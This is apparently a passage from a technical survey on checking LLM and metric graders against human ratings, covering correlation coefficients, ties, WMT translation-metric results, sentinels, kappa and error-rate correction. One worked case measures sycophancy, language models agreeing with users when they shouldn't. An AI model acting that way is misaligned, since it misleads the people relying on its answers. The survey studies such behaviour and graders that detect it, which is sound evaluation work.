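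Correlation is a poor guide to choosing a grader when the absolute level of the scores matters, as when a hospital accepts only answers above 80 points. Hasan, Epstein and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment*, tested ten LLM grader set-ups on clinicians' conversations with simulated patients. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, at different reasoning settings, had almost identical correlations with the human ratings (0.759 and 0.761), but their mean absolute errors were 0.106 and 0.154. The team chose GPT-5.4, although three other set-ups had a higher correlation. The two small models in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) also differed much less in correlation (0.275 and 0.340) than in bias (23 points for one and under 10 for the other).

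*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models as graders that see a reference answer, using 1,994 answers. Thirty-six models reached a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of three human raters. Only 27 of those also matched individual raters' scores about as often as the raters matched each other, after a correction for chance.

### Ties

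People often give two outputs the same score, but graders that compute decimal scores almost never do. In the expert ratings from WMT's 2022 study, Deutsch and colleagues found equal scores for 53% of the pairs of English–German translations of the same text. In most of these pairs, the raters had found no errors in either translation. An early version of the trained grader MetricX gave equal scores to 0.7% of the pairs, and COMET-22 tied 1.3%. An LLM grader, GEMBA with GPT-4, tied about 70% because it used only a few round numbers.

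Tau-b adjusts its denominator for ties but gives no credit for predicting them. Deutsch and colleagues show the effect with six outputs that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One grader gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which puts one pair in the wrong order. A second gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it gives different scores to the outputs in all six pairs that people tied. Tau-b is 0.78 for the first grader and 0.77 for the second. Three older variants of Kendall's coefficient that WMT had used ignore human ties, so they give the second grader a perfect 1.

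Their alternative is pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs that the grader either orders correctly or correctly ties. With $T_{hg}$ for the pairs tied in both sets of scores,

$$\mathrm{acc} = \frac{C+T_{hg}}{C+D+T_h+T_g+T_{hg}}.$$

The two graders now get 0.93 and 0.60. But this measure unfairly penalizes a grader that computes decimal scores, because it never counts 71.3 and 71.4 as a tie, even when the difference means nothing. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add tie calibration. They try each difference between two of the grader's scores as a threshold, treat every pair within that threshold as tied, and keep the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

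In the example with answers A to F, the accuracy without calibration is 8/15, or 0.53. A threshold of 2 points turns D and E (70 and 72) into a correct tie. It also ties D with F (70 and 68), but this doesn't lower the accuracy because the grader already had that pair in the wrong order. The accuracy rises to 9/15, or 0.60, and no other threshold does better. The result is a little odd, because D is now tied with both E and F, while E still beats F.

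The treatment of ties had a large effect on the 2022 rankings. Deutsch and colleagues re-ranked 18 graders on English–German, including a dummy grader that calls every pair a tie:

| Grader | Rank by tau-b | Rank by WMT's older Kendall variant | Rank by accuracy with tie calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| MaTESe | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| GEMBA with GPT-4 | 1 | 15 | 6 |

The older variant, which WMT used until 2020, counted a grader's tie as an error whenever human raters saw a difference. MaTESe, which scores a translation from the errors it detects, gave tied scores to 72% of the pairs and got a correlation of −0.46. Breaking its ties at random would have raised the correlation to about 0.15.

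WMT computed tau-b separately for each source text and averaged the results. The formula divides by zero when a grader gives every translation of a text the same score, so WMT dropped such texts from that grader's average. This left 773 texts in MaTESe's average and 1,133 in MetricX's. MaTESe had the higher average, 0.281 to 0.270, but on the 773 texts that counted for MaTESe, MetricX averaged 0.296. A developer could exploit this by rounding scores so that the hardest texts drop out.

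Pairwise accuracy with tie calibration avoids both problems, but its values need a baseline. The dummy grader reached 53.4%, because people had tied that share of the pairs, and the best grader reached 60.5%. Tie calibration also sets its threshold on the same ratings used to evaluate the grader, and that threshold doesn't always work on new data. For Chinese–English, thresholds from 2021 worked badly on the 2022 ratings and vice versa, probably because the share of ties had risen from 23% to 41%.

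Rewarding ties also assumes that a human tie means equal quality. This is reasonable when experts have searched two translations and found no errors. It is more doubtful on a five-point scale, where two summaries of slightly different quality can both get a 4 because raters can't choose a score between 4 and 5. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* and note that whether a measure is reasonable depends on the setting and the research aims.

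### Comparing the measures themselves

Gao and colleagues also used real data to test 12 measures, each combining one of the three coefficients with one of four ways of grouping the scores, such as pooling all outputs or averaging by system first. They used each measure to compare 32 graders on 30 sets of human ratings covering summaries, translations, stories, dialogue and descriptions of data.

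The team tested each measure's discriminative power, meaning how well it separates two graders. For every pair of graders, they ran many rounds of randomly swapping the two graders' scores. The p-value is the share of rounds that produced a larger gap in correlation than the real one, and a low average across pairs means that the measure usually finds a clear difference. To test ranking consistency, they randomly split the inputs into halves 1,000 times, ranked the graders on each half and checked how similar the two rankings were.

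Pearson's r on all outputs pooled together did best on both tests, with an average p-value of 0.107 and a consistency of 0.774. On the same pooled scores, Spearman reached 0.118 and 0.770, and Kendall 0.125 and 0.753. The choice of coefficient mattered less than how the scores were grouped. Kendall did worse on both tests when computed on one average per system, with an average p-value of 0.381 and a consistency of 0.486.

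These tests show which measures give stable results, but a stable result can still be wrong. In the example with answers A to F, a single very bad answer dominates Pearson's r. If every half of a dataset contains a few such answers, Pearson's r will consistently rank graders by how well they detect them, even if the user cares about differences between good answers.

The remaining test concerned score granularity, the number of different values a grader can return. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo score each output up to ten times on a five-point scale and averaged the results, which allows values such as 3.7. With more runs, Pearson and Spearman correlations with human ratings rose, except when the team averaged scores by system first. Kendall correlations hardly changed. Averaging also reduces random noise, so real data can't show how much of the rise comes from the finer scores alone,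 but a simulation that changed only the number of possible values gave similar results. A study that reports only Kendall's tau-b could therefore miss much of the benefit of running an LLM grader several times.

### The grading scale

The rating scale given in the instructions also affects agreement, even though converting existing scores from 0–10 to 0–5 just halves every number and leaves all three correlations unchanged. Li and colleagues tested the effect of the scale with 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Twelve graduate students and six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored every item on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They could give fractional scores, so even the 0–5 scale allowed fine distinctions.

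The ICC between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The reliability of the students' ratings was above 0.94 on all three scales, so noise in the human ratings explains little of the disagreement between humans and models. The models' judgements changed with the scale, especially on open-ended tasks. After Li and colleagues converted each model's scores to a common range, the average ICC across the three scales was 0.74 for answers in open-ended conversations, compared with about 0.95 for judging whether a text is toxic.

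This is decent evidence that scores from different scales are not interchangeable, so a grader should be validated on the scale it will use later. It is weaker evidence that 0–5 is best. The sentence-similarity task, the closest of the six to comparing an answer with a reference, had its highest agreement on 0–100 (0.928, against 0.905 on 0–5), and the conversation task did best on 0–10. With 25 items per task, differences like these could easily be chance.

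### Why "strong correlation" has no fixed meaning

Researchers often describe a coefficient with a word such as "strong", but the word depends on which table of thresholds they use. Akoglu (2018), in *User's guide to correlation coefficients*, compares three common tables. A correlation of 0.7 is "strong" in the psychology table, "very strong" in the political science table and "moderate" in the medical table. Mate, Bushnell and colleagues (2022), in *What is with all these different correlation thresholds?*, found 25 different sets of thresholds in the literature.

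Han and colleagues call correlations of 0.80 and above "very strong" and those from 0.60 to 0.79 "strong", citing Akoglu for these "widely accepted conventions". But their bands match none of Akoglu's three tables, and Akoglu concludes that there are no absolute rules. Reiter, in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), calls anything below 0.70 "low" and requires 0.85 for "high". These thresholds come from a German institute that decides when a laboratory measurement can stand in for a patient's actual outcome. Whether a grader can stand in for human raters is a similar question, but the same cut-offs may not suit both.

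The same correlation can be strong in one study and mediocre in another, so no single table of labels can suit every study. A correlation of 0.55 is close to the best possible result if noise in the ratings caps it at 0.60, but mediocre if the cap is 0.95. The label also depends on which coefficient the study reports. By Han and colleagues' bands, the grader that scored answers A to F has a "very strong" correlation with the human scores under Pearson's r, but a "weak" one under Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau-b.

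## Comparing whole systems or single outputs

The same grader can look excellent or useless depending on how a study groups the scores before computing a correlation. Suppose three systems, A, B and C, each answer a hard, a medium and an easy question, and a person and a grader both score the nine answers from 0 to 100.

| Question | Human: A | Human: B | Human: C | Grader: A | Grader: B | Grader: C |
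|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 28 | 22 | 40 | 22 | 40 | 28 |
| Medium | 47 | 65 | 53 | 53 | 47 | 65 |
| Easy | 72 | 78 | 90 | 69 | 75 | 87 |
| Average | 49 | 55 | 61 | 48 | 54 | 60 |

There are four common ways to group these scores. With Pearson's r, they give very different results:

- One average per system: the bottom row alone gives a correlation of 1.00. This is the system-level correlation.
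- All outputs pooled: the nine human scores and the nine grader scores have a correlation of 0.87.
- Within a system: each system's three answers give a separate correlation (0.97, 0.81 and 0.91), and the average is 0.90.
- Within an item: each question gives a separate correlation across the three systems (−0.5, −0.5 and 1), and the average is 0.00.

The last three are item-level correlations because they use the scores of single outputs. If a paper reports only a "correlation with human ratings", it could be any of the four. This grader ranks the systems perfectly, but it picks the best answer to only one question out of three, the average result of picking at random.

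### Why averaging helps, and when it doesn't

On the hard question, the grader overrates B by 18 points and underrates C by 12. On the medium question it makes the opposite errors, so they cancel in the averages. Real errors don't cancel this exactly, but if they are independent, the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of items.

Suppose B is really 3 points better than A, and the grader's error in the difference between their answers to one question has a standard deviation of 20 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the grader puts B ahead on 56% of questions. Averaged over 400 questions, the error has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the grader puts B ahead 99.9% of the time.

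If the grader also has a bias like BLEU's against a system that paraphrases freely, and takes 5 points off every answer B gives, the expected difference becomes 2 points in A's favor. With 400 questions, the grader wrongly ranks A first 98% of the time, and more questions would raise that error rate.

Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, measured how much of graders' error comes from each source. They used human ratings of 261 translation systems (1,324 pairs) from WMT's 2016–2019 studies and of 17 summarization systems. For each pair, they repeatedly resampled the existing outputs and ratings and checked whether the same system scored higher under both the grader and the human ratings.

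On translation, BERTScore disagreed with the human ratings in 10.2% of comparisons. Bias accounted for 8.6 percentage points, the share of comparisons BERTScore would get wrong even with unlimited outputs and noise-free ratings. Variance added 1.3 points and noise in the ratings added 0.3. BLEU disagreed in 14.1% of comparisons, with bias accounting for 12.7 points. On summaries, ROUGE disagreed in 29.6%, nearly all of it due to bias. Scoring more outputs would therefore have reduced disagreement very little.

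Wei and Jia treat human ratings as unbiased but noisy, so a small sample of ratings can identify the wrong system as better more often than a slightly biased grader does. In translation, they found that some graders outperformed human raters when there were few ratings or when the two systems were close in quality. They mention a case from WMT's 2020 study in which the first human evaluation disagreed with most graders about a pair of systems, but a second agreed with them. However, the ratings are unbiased only because Wei and Jia define a system's true quality as the average of infinitely many such ratings. Any preference shared by all the raters, such as one for longer answers, therefore counts as part of true quality.

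A difference between two systems' grader scores can thus be statistically significant without reflecting a difference that people would notice. Using the 2025 WMT data, Lavie and colleagues estimated how far apart two systems' scores must be for an 80% chance of a significant difference. For BLEU, a gap of 0.87 points gave that chance of a significant difference in BLEU scores, but a gap of 3.0 points was needed for the same chance in human ratings. For GPT-4.1, the two figures were 1.5 and 6.1 points on a 100-point scale. Bias explains only part of this, since the human ratings are noisy and may miss some real differences.

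### Why pooling misleads

Pooling all outputs rewards a grader both for telling good answers from bad ones and for telling hard questions from easy ones. A grader could ignore the answers and give each one 30 if the question is hard, 55 if it is medium and 80 if it is easy. On the nine answers above, this grader's pooled correlation with the human scores is 0.94, higher than the 0.87 of the grader that read the answers. Grouping by system doesn't reveal the problem, because the average correlation within a system is 0.97. Only comparing system averages or grouping by question does, since this grader gives all three systems the same average and all three answers to a question the same score.

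This may partly explain why pooled correlations gave the most stable rankings of graders in the study by Gao, Hu and colleagues, discussed in the previous section. Differences in difficulty between items are often large and easy to detect, so a measure that scores graders higher for detecting them could well be stable without being useful for comparing systems.

Differences between languages cause the same problem on a larger scale. A grader may score translations into one language lower than equally good translations into another. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested this with artificial translations of controlled quality and found such a bias among nine graders. As a result, averaging scores over languages gave results inconsistent with human judgement. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an LLM grader whose developers, for this reason, rank systems separately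 for each language pair. WMT also computes its agreement figures per language pair and then averages them.

### Sentinel graders

Researchers can test for such shortcuts by including graders that have to rely on them. WMT calls these graders sentinels. Developers train sentinels on earlier human ratings, as they do other graders, but withhold information that a proper grader would need. If a sentinel still does well, graders can succeed in the study without comparing the output with its source or reference.

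The 2025 study included two sentinel graders. One reads only the source text, so it can estimate how hard the text is but can't judge the translation. The other, mentioned earlier, reads only the translation and can judge little besides how natural it sounds. Lavie and colleagues measured item-level agreement by pairwise accuracy with tie calibration, comparing only translations of the same text. The source-only sentinel gives all of these the same score, so it is counted as correct only where the human raters also gave a tie. It scored 0.193 on the 14 language pairs with references, and 0.509 at the system level, where random guessing gets about 0.5. Under this design, a grader therefore could not score well just by estimating item difficulty.

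The 0.193 also provides a baseline for the other graders. If the raters tied 19.3% of pairs, a grader that ordered every pair at random, without ties, would get half of the remaining 80.7% right, or about 0.40. The best grader on single outputs, YiSi-1, scored 0.558. The translation-only sentinel scored 0.494, more than halfway from random ordering to YiSi-1. This may be because fluent translations also tend to be accurate, or because fluency influenced the raters. Most of the differences between serious graders in that study were small compared with what a grader can achieve from the translation alone.

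### Soft pairwise accuracy

At the system level, the correlation is computed from only a few averages, so it can be high by chance. Wei and Jia point out that one very good or very bad system can inflate Pearson's r, as a single bad answer did in the previous section. From 2021 to 2023, WMT avoided this by using pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the grader and the human raters put in the same order. But this measure gives pairs that are too close to rank reliably the same weight as pairs with an obvious difference.

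WMT now uses soft pairwise accuracy, which also takes into account how certain each ordering is. For two systems $i$ and $j$, the human ratings give a one-sided p-value, $p^h_{ij}$. This is the probability of seeing at least as large an advantage for system $i$ if the two systems were equally good. A value near 0 is strong evidence that $i$ is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence for $j$, and 0.5 means the ratings favor neither. The grader's scores give a second p-value, $p^g_{ij}$, in the same way. With $N$ systems,

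$$\mathrm{SPA} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\left|p^h_{ij}-p^g_{ij}\right|\right).$$

The table shows what a grader would earn for a single pair.

| Human p-value | Grader p-value | Plain accuracy | Soft accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.02 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0.02 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.48 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.53 |

In the second and third rows, the grader's scores give almost no evidence of a difference, but plain accuracy drops from 1 to 0. In the last row, the scores give strong evidence of a difference that the human ratings don't support, yet plain accuracy is still 1.

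Soft and plain accuracy gave similar results in 2025. For GPT-4.1 both were 0.849, and for chrF they were 0.789 and 0.783 respectively. But soft accuracy separated graders better. Lavie and colleagues sorted the graders into clusters according to whether the differences between them were statistically significant, and got 20 clusters with soft accuracy and 10 with plain accuracy. The number of clusters is a rough guide, because their procedure can put two statistically indistinguishable graders into different clusters. The p-values are also slightly wrong for BLEU and chrF, because WMT saves computation by averaging their scores for single outputs, and a corpus BLEU score is not such an average.

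### The 2025 results

The 2025 study gave nearly opposite rankings at the two levels. These are averages over the 14 language pairs with references:

| Grader | Reads a reference | Systems (soft pairwise accuracy) | Single outputs (pairwise accuracy with tie calibration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER with OpenAI's o3 | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
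| GEMBA-v2 with GPT-4.1 mini | no | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Translation-only sentinel | no | 0.572 | 0.494 |

GPT-4.1 was the best grader for ranking systems, but every reference-based grader in the table scored higher on single outputs. ChrF scored 0.06 below GPT-4.1 on systems and 0.065 above it on single outputs. TASER was the only grader near the top in both columns.

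Lavie and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the strong showing of the older graders, including harder and longer texts and translations that varied more in quality. They also checked whether soft pairwise accuracy was responsible, but the older graders also did well under plain accuracy. The choice of texts could be another factor. WMT used chrF to pick texts with diverse translations for the human raters, which may have favored graders that compare characters or words, because the translations differed widely in wording.

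Ties probably account for some of the LLM graders' poor results on single outputs. Claude 4 was one of the best graders at ranking systems, yet its score of 0.352 on single outputs is below the 0.40 expected from random ordering. LLM graders often give both outputs in a pair the same score, as GEMBA did in the 2022 data. Tie calibration can turn small differences into ties but can't break existing ties, so the grader loses credit on every tied pair where the human raters preferred one output. Averaging over hundreds of texts largely removes this problem, because two systems rarely have exactly the same average.

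### Whether the pattern held in 2026

It did not hold on single outputs. In the official 2026 results that *Hy-MT3* reprints, the best LLM graders led at both levels. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.920 on systems and 0.735 on single outputs, almost matching Gemini 3.6 Flash. BERTScore had been among the top three on single outputs a year earlier but fell well behind chrF.

The figures for single outputs are not comparable with those from 2025, because WMT replaced pairwise accuracy with pairwise difference Pearson. DiIanni and Deutsch, in *Don’t Sweat the Small Stuff*, introduced this measure. For two translations of the same text, it takes the difference between their human scores and the difference between their grader scores. It then computes one Pearson correlation over all such differences, from all the texts together:

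$$\mathrm{PDP} = r\big(\,h_{ik}-h_{jk},\; g_{ik}-g_{jk}\,\big),$$

where $h_{ik}$ and $g_{ik}$ are the human and grader scores of system $i$'s translation of text $k$. Subtraction removes anything that raises or lowers all the scores for a text equally, so a grader gains nothing by recognizing hard texts. DiIanni and Deutsch report that the measure ranked the sentinels properly on WMT's 2024 data. The 2026 version is "screen-based", which presumably means that it compares only translations that a rater saw side by side, since the new rating method shows three at once.

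Pairwise difference Pearson gives more weight to large differences, so misranking two nearly equal translations hardly matters. Pairwise accuracy penalizes that mistake as much as misranking an excellent translation and a useless one. The new measure treats a tie as a difference of zero, which does little harm if the two translations are close in quality. This suits LLM graders with coarse scores, so some of their gain may come from the change of measure. But a few disastrous translations can dominate the result, as they can with Pearson's r.

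The models, languages, references and rating method also changed, and only recalculating the 2025 results with the new measure would show how much each change contributed. The system-level figures are easier to compare because WMT used soft pairwise accuracy in both years. By that measure, the best LLM grader's lead over chrF shrank from 0.060 in 2025 to 0.034 in 2026. So chrF, which counts shared characters, still ranked translation systems fairly well in 2026, but the best LLM graders were clearly better at judging single translations.

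Large commercial models may not be necessary for this. The official findings paper is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the conference program on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page.

### Which level suits which use

Someone who wants to know which of several models is best overall needs a grader that agrees with human ratings at the system level, and soft pairwise accuracy measures this agreement well. Low agreement on single outputs is acceptable if the grader's errors are independent, the test set is large, and the grader's bias is about equal for all the models. Equal bias is more plausible for two versions of one model than for models from different companies, which may write in very different styles.

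To choose the best of several answers to the same question, a grader must rank those answers as human raters do. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, a competition for graders of translated speech, measures this with Kendall's tau-b within each source, and uses soft pairwise accuracy to measure how well graders rank systems.

Agreement within items also matters when developers use a grader's score as a reward in training. Many training methods sample several answers to one question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If the nine answers at the start of this section were such samples, training would reinforce B's answer to the hard question, which the human rater considered the worst of the three. The system-level correlation, though perfect, would not reveal this. Training repeats the comparison many thousands of times, so a small bias within items can add up.

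Filtering is different because it usually involves one system and many inputs. A company that publishes good translations automatically and sends the rest to an editor needs to compare that system's outputs with each other, so the correlation within the system is more relevant. A grader can legitimately give lower scores to translations of hard texts if those translations are worse. But a grader that detects only difficulty would miss a serious mistake in an easy text, so a sentinel is still a useful comparison.

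A filter also needs a threshold, and a correlation doesn't show where to set it or how much harm a slightly wrong choice would do. For 2026, WMT added a separate task in which graders label each translation as error-free or not. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe two graders that separated good translations from bad ones about equally well across all possible thresholds. One was slightly more accurate at its best threshold, but its accuracy fell quickly on either side, while the other worked well over a wider range. Garland and Berger wanted that wider range for their own entry because WMT had changed its rating method, and a threshold chosen on the 2025 ratings might no longer be the best one.

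## Checking graders that mark answers right or wrong

Testing a model on factual questions, like filtering translations, requires a yes or no for each output. For short answers, the grader is now usually an LLM that is given the reference and returns "correct" or "incorrect". Checking it mostly means counting its mistakes and seeing whether it more often accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones.

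The older method is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference, usually ignoring capitals. It is quick and repeatable, but it rejects many good answers. For *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,191 riddles from native speakers of 51 languages. A German one asks for the name of "the German 9/11", and its reference answer is "Schicksalstag" ("day of fate"), a name for 9 November. Exact match rejects "Schicksalstag der Deutschen" ("the Germans' day of fate"), which a native speaker accepted. Across the benchmark, exact match rejected about 47% of the correct answers.

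### Two kinds of mistake

A grader can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. The confusion matrix is a table that counts both mistakes and both kinds of success. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people check the facts in 141 short answers from two models. Exact match did as follows:

| | Human: correct | Human: wrong |
|---|---|---|
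| Exact match: correct | 67 | 0 |
| Exact match: wrong | 48 | 26 |

Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, here 67 of 115, or 58%. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 26 of 26, or 100%. All the grader's mistakes are rejections of correct answers, so they don't cancel out. The models got 48% of the questions right by exact match and 82% by human judgement.

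A looser rule, which accepts any answer containing a reference, cut the wrongly rejected answers from 48 to 19 but accepted 2 of the 26 wrong ones. On a later set of 384 answers, many of them from chatbots, Feng and colleagues estimated these error rates:

| Grader | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% |
| Answer contains a reference | 28% | 6% |
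| LLM grader with the references | 20% | 3% |

The LLM grader beats the looser rule on both counts, but it still rejects a fifth of the correct answers.

### Why 95% agreement can mean little

Many studies report only raw agreement, the share of answers on which the grader and the human give the same verdict. If a model gets 95% of the questions right, a grader that marks every answer right has 95% agreement.

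Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If people accept a share $h$ of the answers and the grader accepts a share $g$, two unrelated sets of verdicts would still agree on a share $p_e$ by chance. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = hg + (1-h)(1-g).$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The table shows three made-up studies of 2,000 answers, each with 95% raw agreement. The "careful" grader has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

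| Grader | Share of answers correct | Correct: accepted / rejected | Wrong: accepted / rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 95% | 1,900 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0.00 |
| Careful | 95% | 1,805 / 95 | 5 / 95 | 0.63 |
| Careful | 50% | 950 / 50 | 50 / 950 | 0.90 |

Kappa shows that the first grader is poor. But it also differs greatly between the two mixes of answers for the careful grader, even though that grader hasn't changed. Its kappa is lower when wrong answers are rare because half of its rejections (95 of 190) are then mistakes. A kappa from one mix of answers therefore doesn't carry over to another, which is a good reason to report sensitivity and specificity as well.

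*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM to grade answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against criteria that the same model drew up from the official answers. On 200 verdicts, the grader agreed with one reviewer 89.5% of the time, and a second reviewer agreed with the first 94.5% of the time. The corresponding kappas are lower, at 0.69 and 0.82, because kappa corrects for chance agreement and about two-thirds of the verdicts would have matched by chance. The grader disagreed with the first reviewer almost twice as often as the second reviewer did, mostly because it was too lenient.

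### TruthfulQA's "all-false" baseline

*TruthfulQA* (2021), an early validation study of right-or-wrong grading, guarded against this problem by including a trivial grader that calls every answer false. The benchmark tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and each question comes with both true and false reference answers. One grading method subtracted an answer's similarity to the closest false reference from its similarity to the closest true one. *TruthfulQA* measured similarity with word overlap (ROUGE), a trained grader (BLEURT), and a measure based on GPT-3, then compared the results with human labels of truthfulness. If 70% of a model's answers are false, the trivial grader is right 70% of the time, so a similarity-based grader has to be right more often than that to be useful.

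Adding false references doesn't fix the weakness of word overlap seen in the medicine example. If a model is asked whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, it might truthfully answer "Nothing suggests it causes arthritis". That answer shares three words with the false reference "Yes, it causes arthritis" and only one with the true reference "No, it is harmless".

The team also fine-tuned a version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to label answers as true or false. Its training data included about 6,900 examples taken from the benchmark's reference answers, but it received only the question and the answer when grading. Later research favors giving the grader the reference as well. Feng and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that LLM graders without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit. Trained graders that compare answers with references can also score wrong answers too high.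 BEM, one of the two that Feng and colleagues tested, gave wrong answers an average score of 0.40 out of 1.

### A worked case: 24 false alarms

A grader can have high agreement with human ratings and a high kappa and still produce a badly wrong headline figure. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users when they shouldn't. Their LLM grader decides whether a response contains inappropriate agreement. It uses information about whether the user's claim is valid instead of a reference answer, but the arithmetic is the same as for question answering.

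Three of the researchers labelled 299 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts. They first worked separately, then discussed the responses they disagreed on, and each chose a final label. The grader's verdict matched the majority label on 275 responses, or 92%.

| Inappropriate agreement? | Human majority: yes | Human majority: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: yes | 131 | 24 | 155 |
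| Grader: no | 0 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 131 | 168 | 299 |

Chance agreement is $(155 \times 131 + 144 \times 168)/299^2 = 0.498$, so kappa is $(0.920-0.498)/(1-0.498) = 0.84$. With "yes" as the positive verdict, sensitivity is 131/131, or 100%, and specificity is 144/168, or 85.7%.

All 24 disagreements are false alarms, so the grader marks inappropriate agreement in 51.8% of the responses, compared with 43.8% for the human majority. The three people's individual rates ranged from 36.8% to 46.5%, all below the grader's.

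Hard-to-judge responses can't explain most of the excess, because 18 of the 24 false alarms were on responses that all three people had cleared. The grader disagreed with the majority more often when the humans split two to one (21% of responses) than when they were unanimous (7%), but unanimous cases were far more common.

### Correcting the headline figure

If the grader's error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their effect. Let $\theta$ be the true share of positive cases, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The grader's positive verdicts consist of the true cases it catches and the false alarms:

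$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed it for LLM graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

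For the sycophancy grader, $\theta = (0.518 + 0.857 - 1)/(0.857 + 1 - 1) = 0.438$, which matches the human figure. The formula always gives the human figure on the sample used to estimate the error rates, so this match is not evidence that the correction works. The correction is useful for responses that nobody has labelled. For example, if the grader flagged 30% of another model's responses, the corrected figure would be 18%.

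The correction also affects comparisons. When two conditions have the same error rates, the true difference equals the raw difference divided by $q_0+q_1-1$. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points. Dividing by 0.857 gives 8.1 points. A grader with constant error rates makes such effects look smaller than they are, so in this case the uncorrected comparison is less misleading than the uncorrected level.

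### When the correction breaks

The formula can give impossible results. If the sycophancy grader flagged only 10% of a model's responses, the corrected share would be −5%, because the grader should have flagged about 14% through false alarms alone. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to an LLM's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of items from scientific reviews, sets negative results to zero. A clearly negative result may also mean that the error rates in the validation sample don't apply to the new data.

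A grader's errors are most harmful when their rates differ between the models being graded. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. The grader, Mistral Large, was given each model's reasoning, but not its final answer or a reference, and judged whether the reasoning led to the right choice. It marked 99% of Qwen's correct responses as correct, but only 75% of Gemma's.

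Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Fiedler then corrected both models' scores with error rates measured on Qwen alone, as a team might do to reduce labelling, and Gemma fell 33.0 points behind. The correction divides the difference between the models by $q_0+q_1-1$, which was only 0.38 for Qwen's responses, so it multiplied a difference that already had the wrong sign by about 2.6.

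Measuring each model's error rates separately removes this bias but requires many labels. Fiedler had about 240 labelled biology questions per model. Correcting Gemma's score with its own error rates gave an estimated accuracy of 57.5%, with a confidence interval from 0 to 100%, when its true accuracy was 76.6%. The correction divides by $q_0+q_1-1$, which was only 0.09 for Gemma, so small errors in the estimated rates caused large errors in the estimated accuracy. Even for better graders, error rates estimated from few labels are imprecise. If a validation sample contains only ten wrong answers, a single verdict changes the estimated specificity by ten percentage points. The sycophancy grader had no misses in 131 cases, but its true miss rate could still be about 2%.

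Fiedler's grader had no reference, which made its task harder, and better graders magnify errors less. But giving a grader a reference doesn't make its error rates equal across models. Nguyen and colleagues used two LLM graders with references and found them most lenient towards the strongest models. Both graders accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that native speakers had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. This may be because a strong model's wrong answers are more plausible.

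### Checking subgroups

Splitting the validation results by question type and by the model that wrote the answer can reveal such differences. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) split their results both ways in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* Their grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared short answers with references. Two people then labelled 400 answers, 80 from each of five datasets, without seeing the grader's verdicts. Overall kappa was 0.97 between the grader and one person, 0.93 between the grader and the other, and 0.95 between the two people.

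| Dataset | Two people | Grader and person 1 | Grader and person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath (mathematics) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| OpenR1-Math (mathematics) | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
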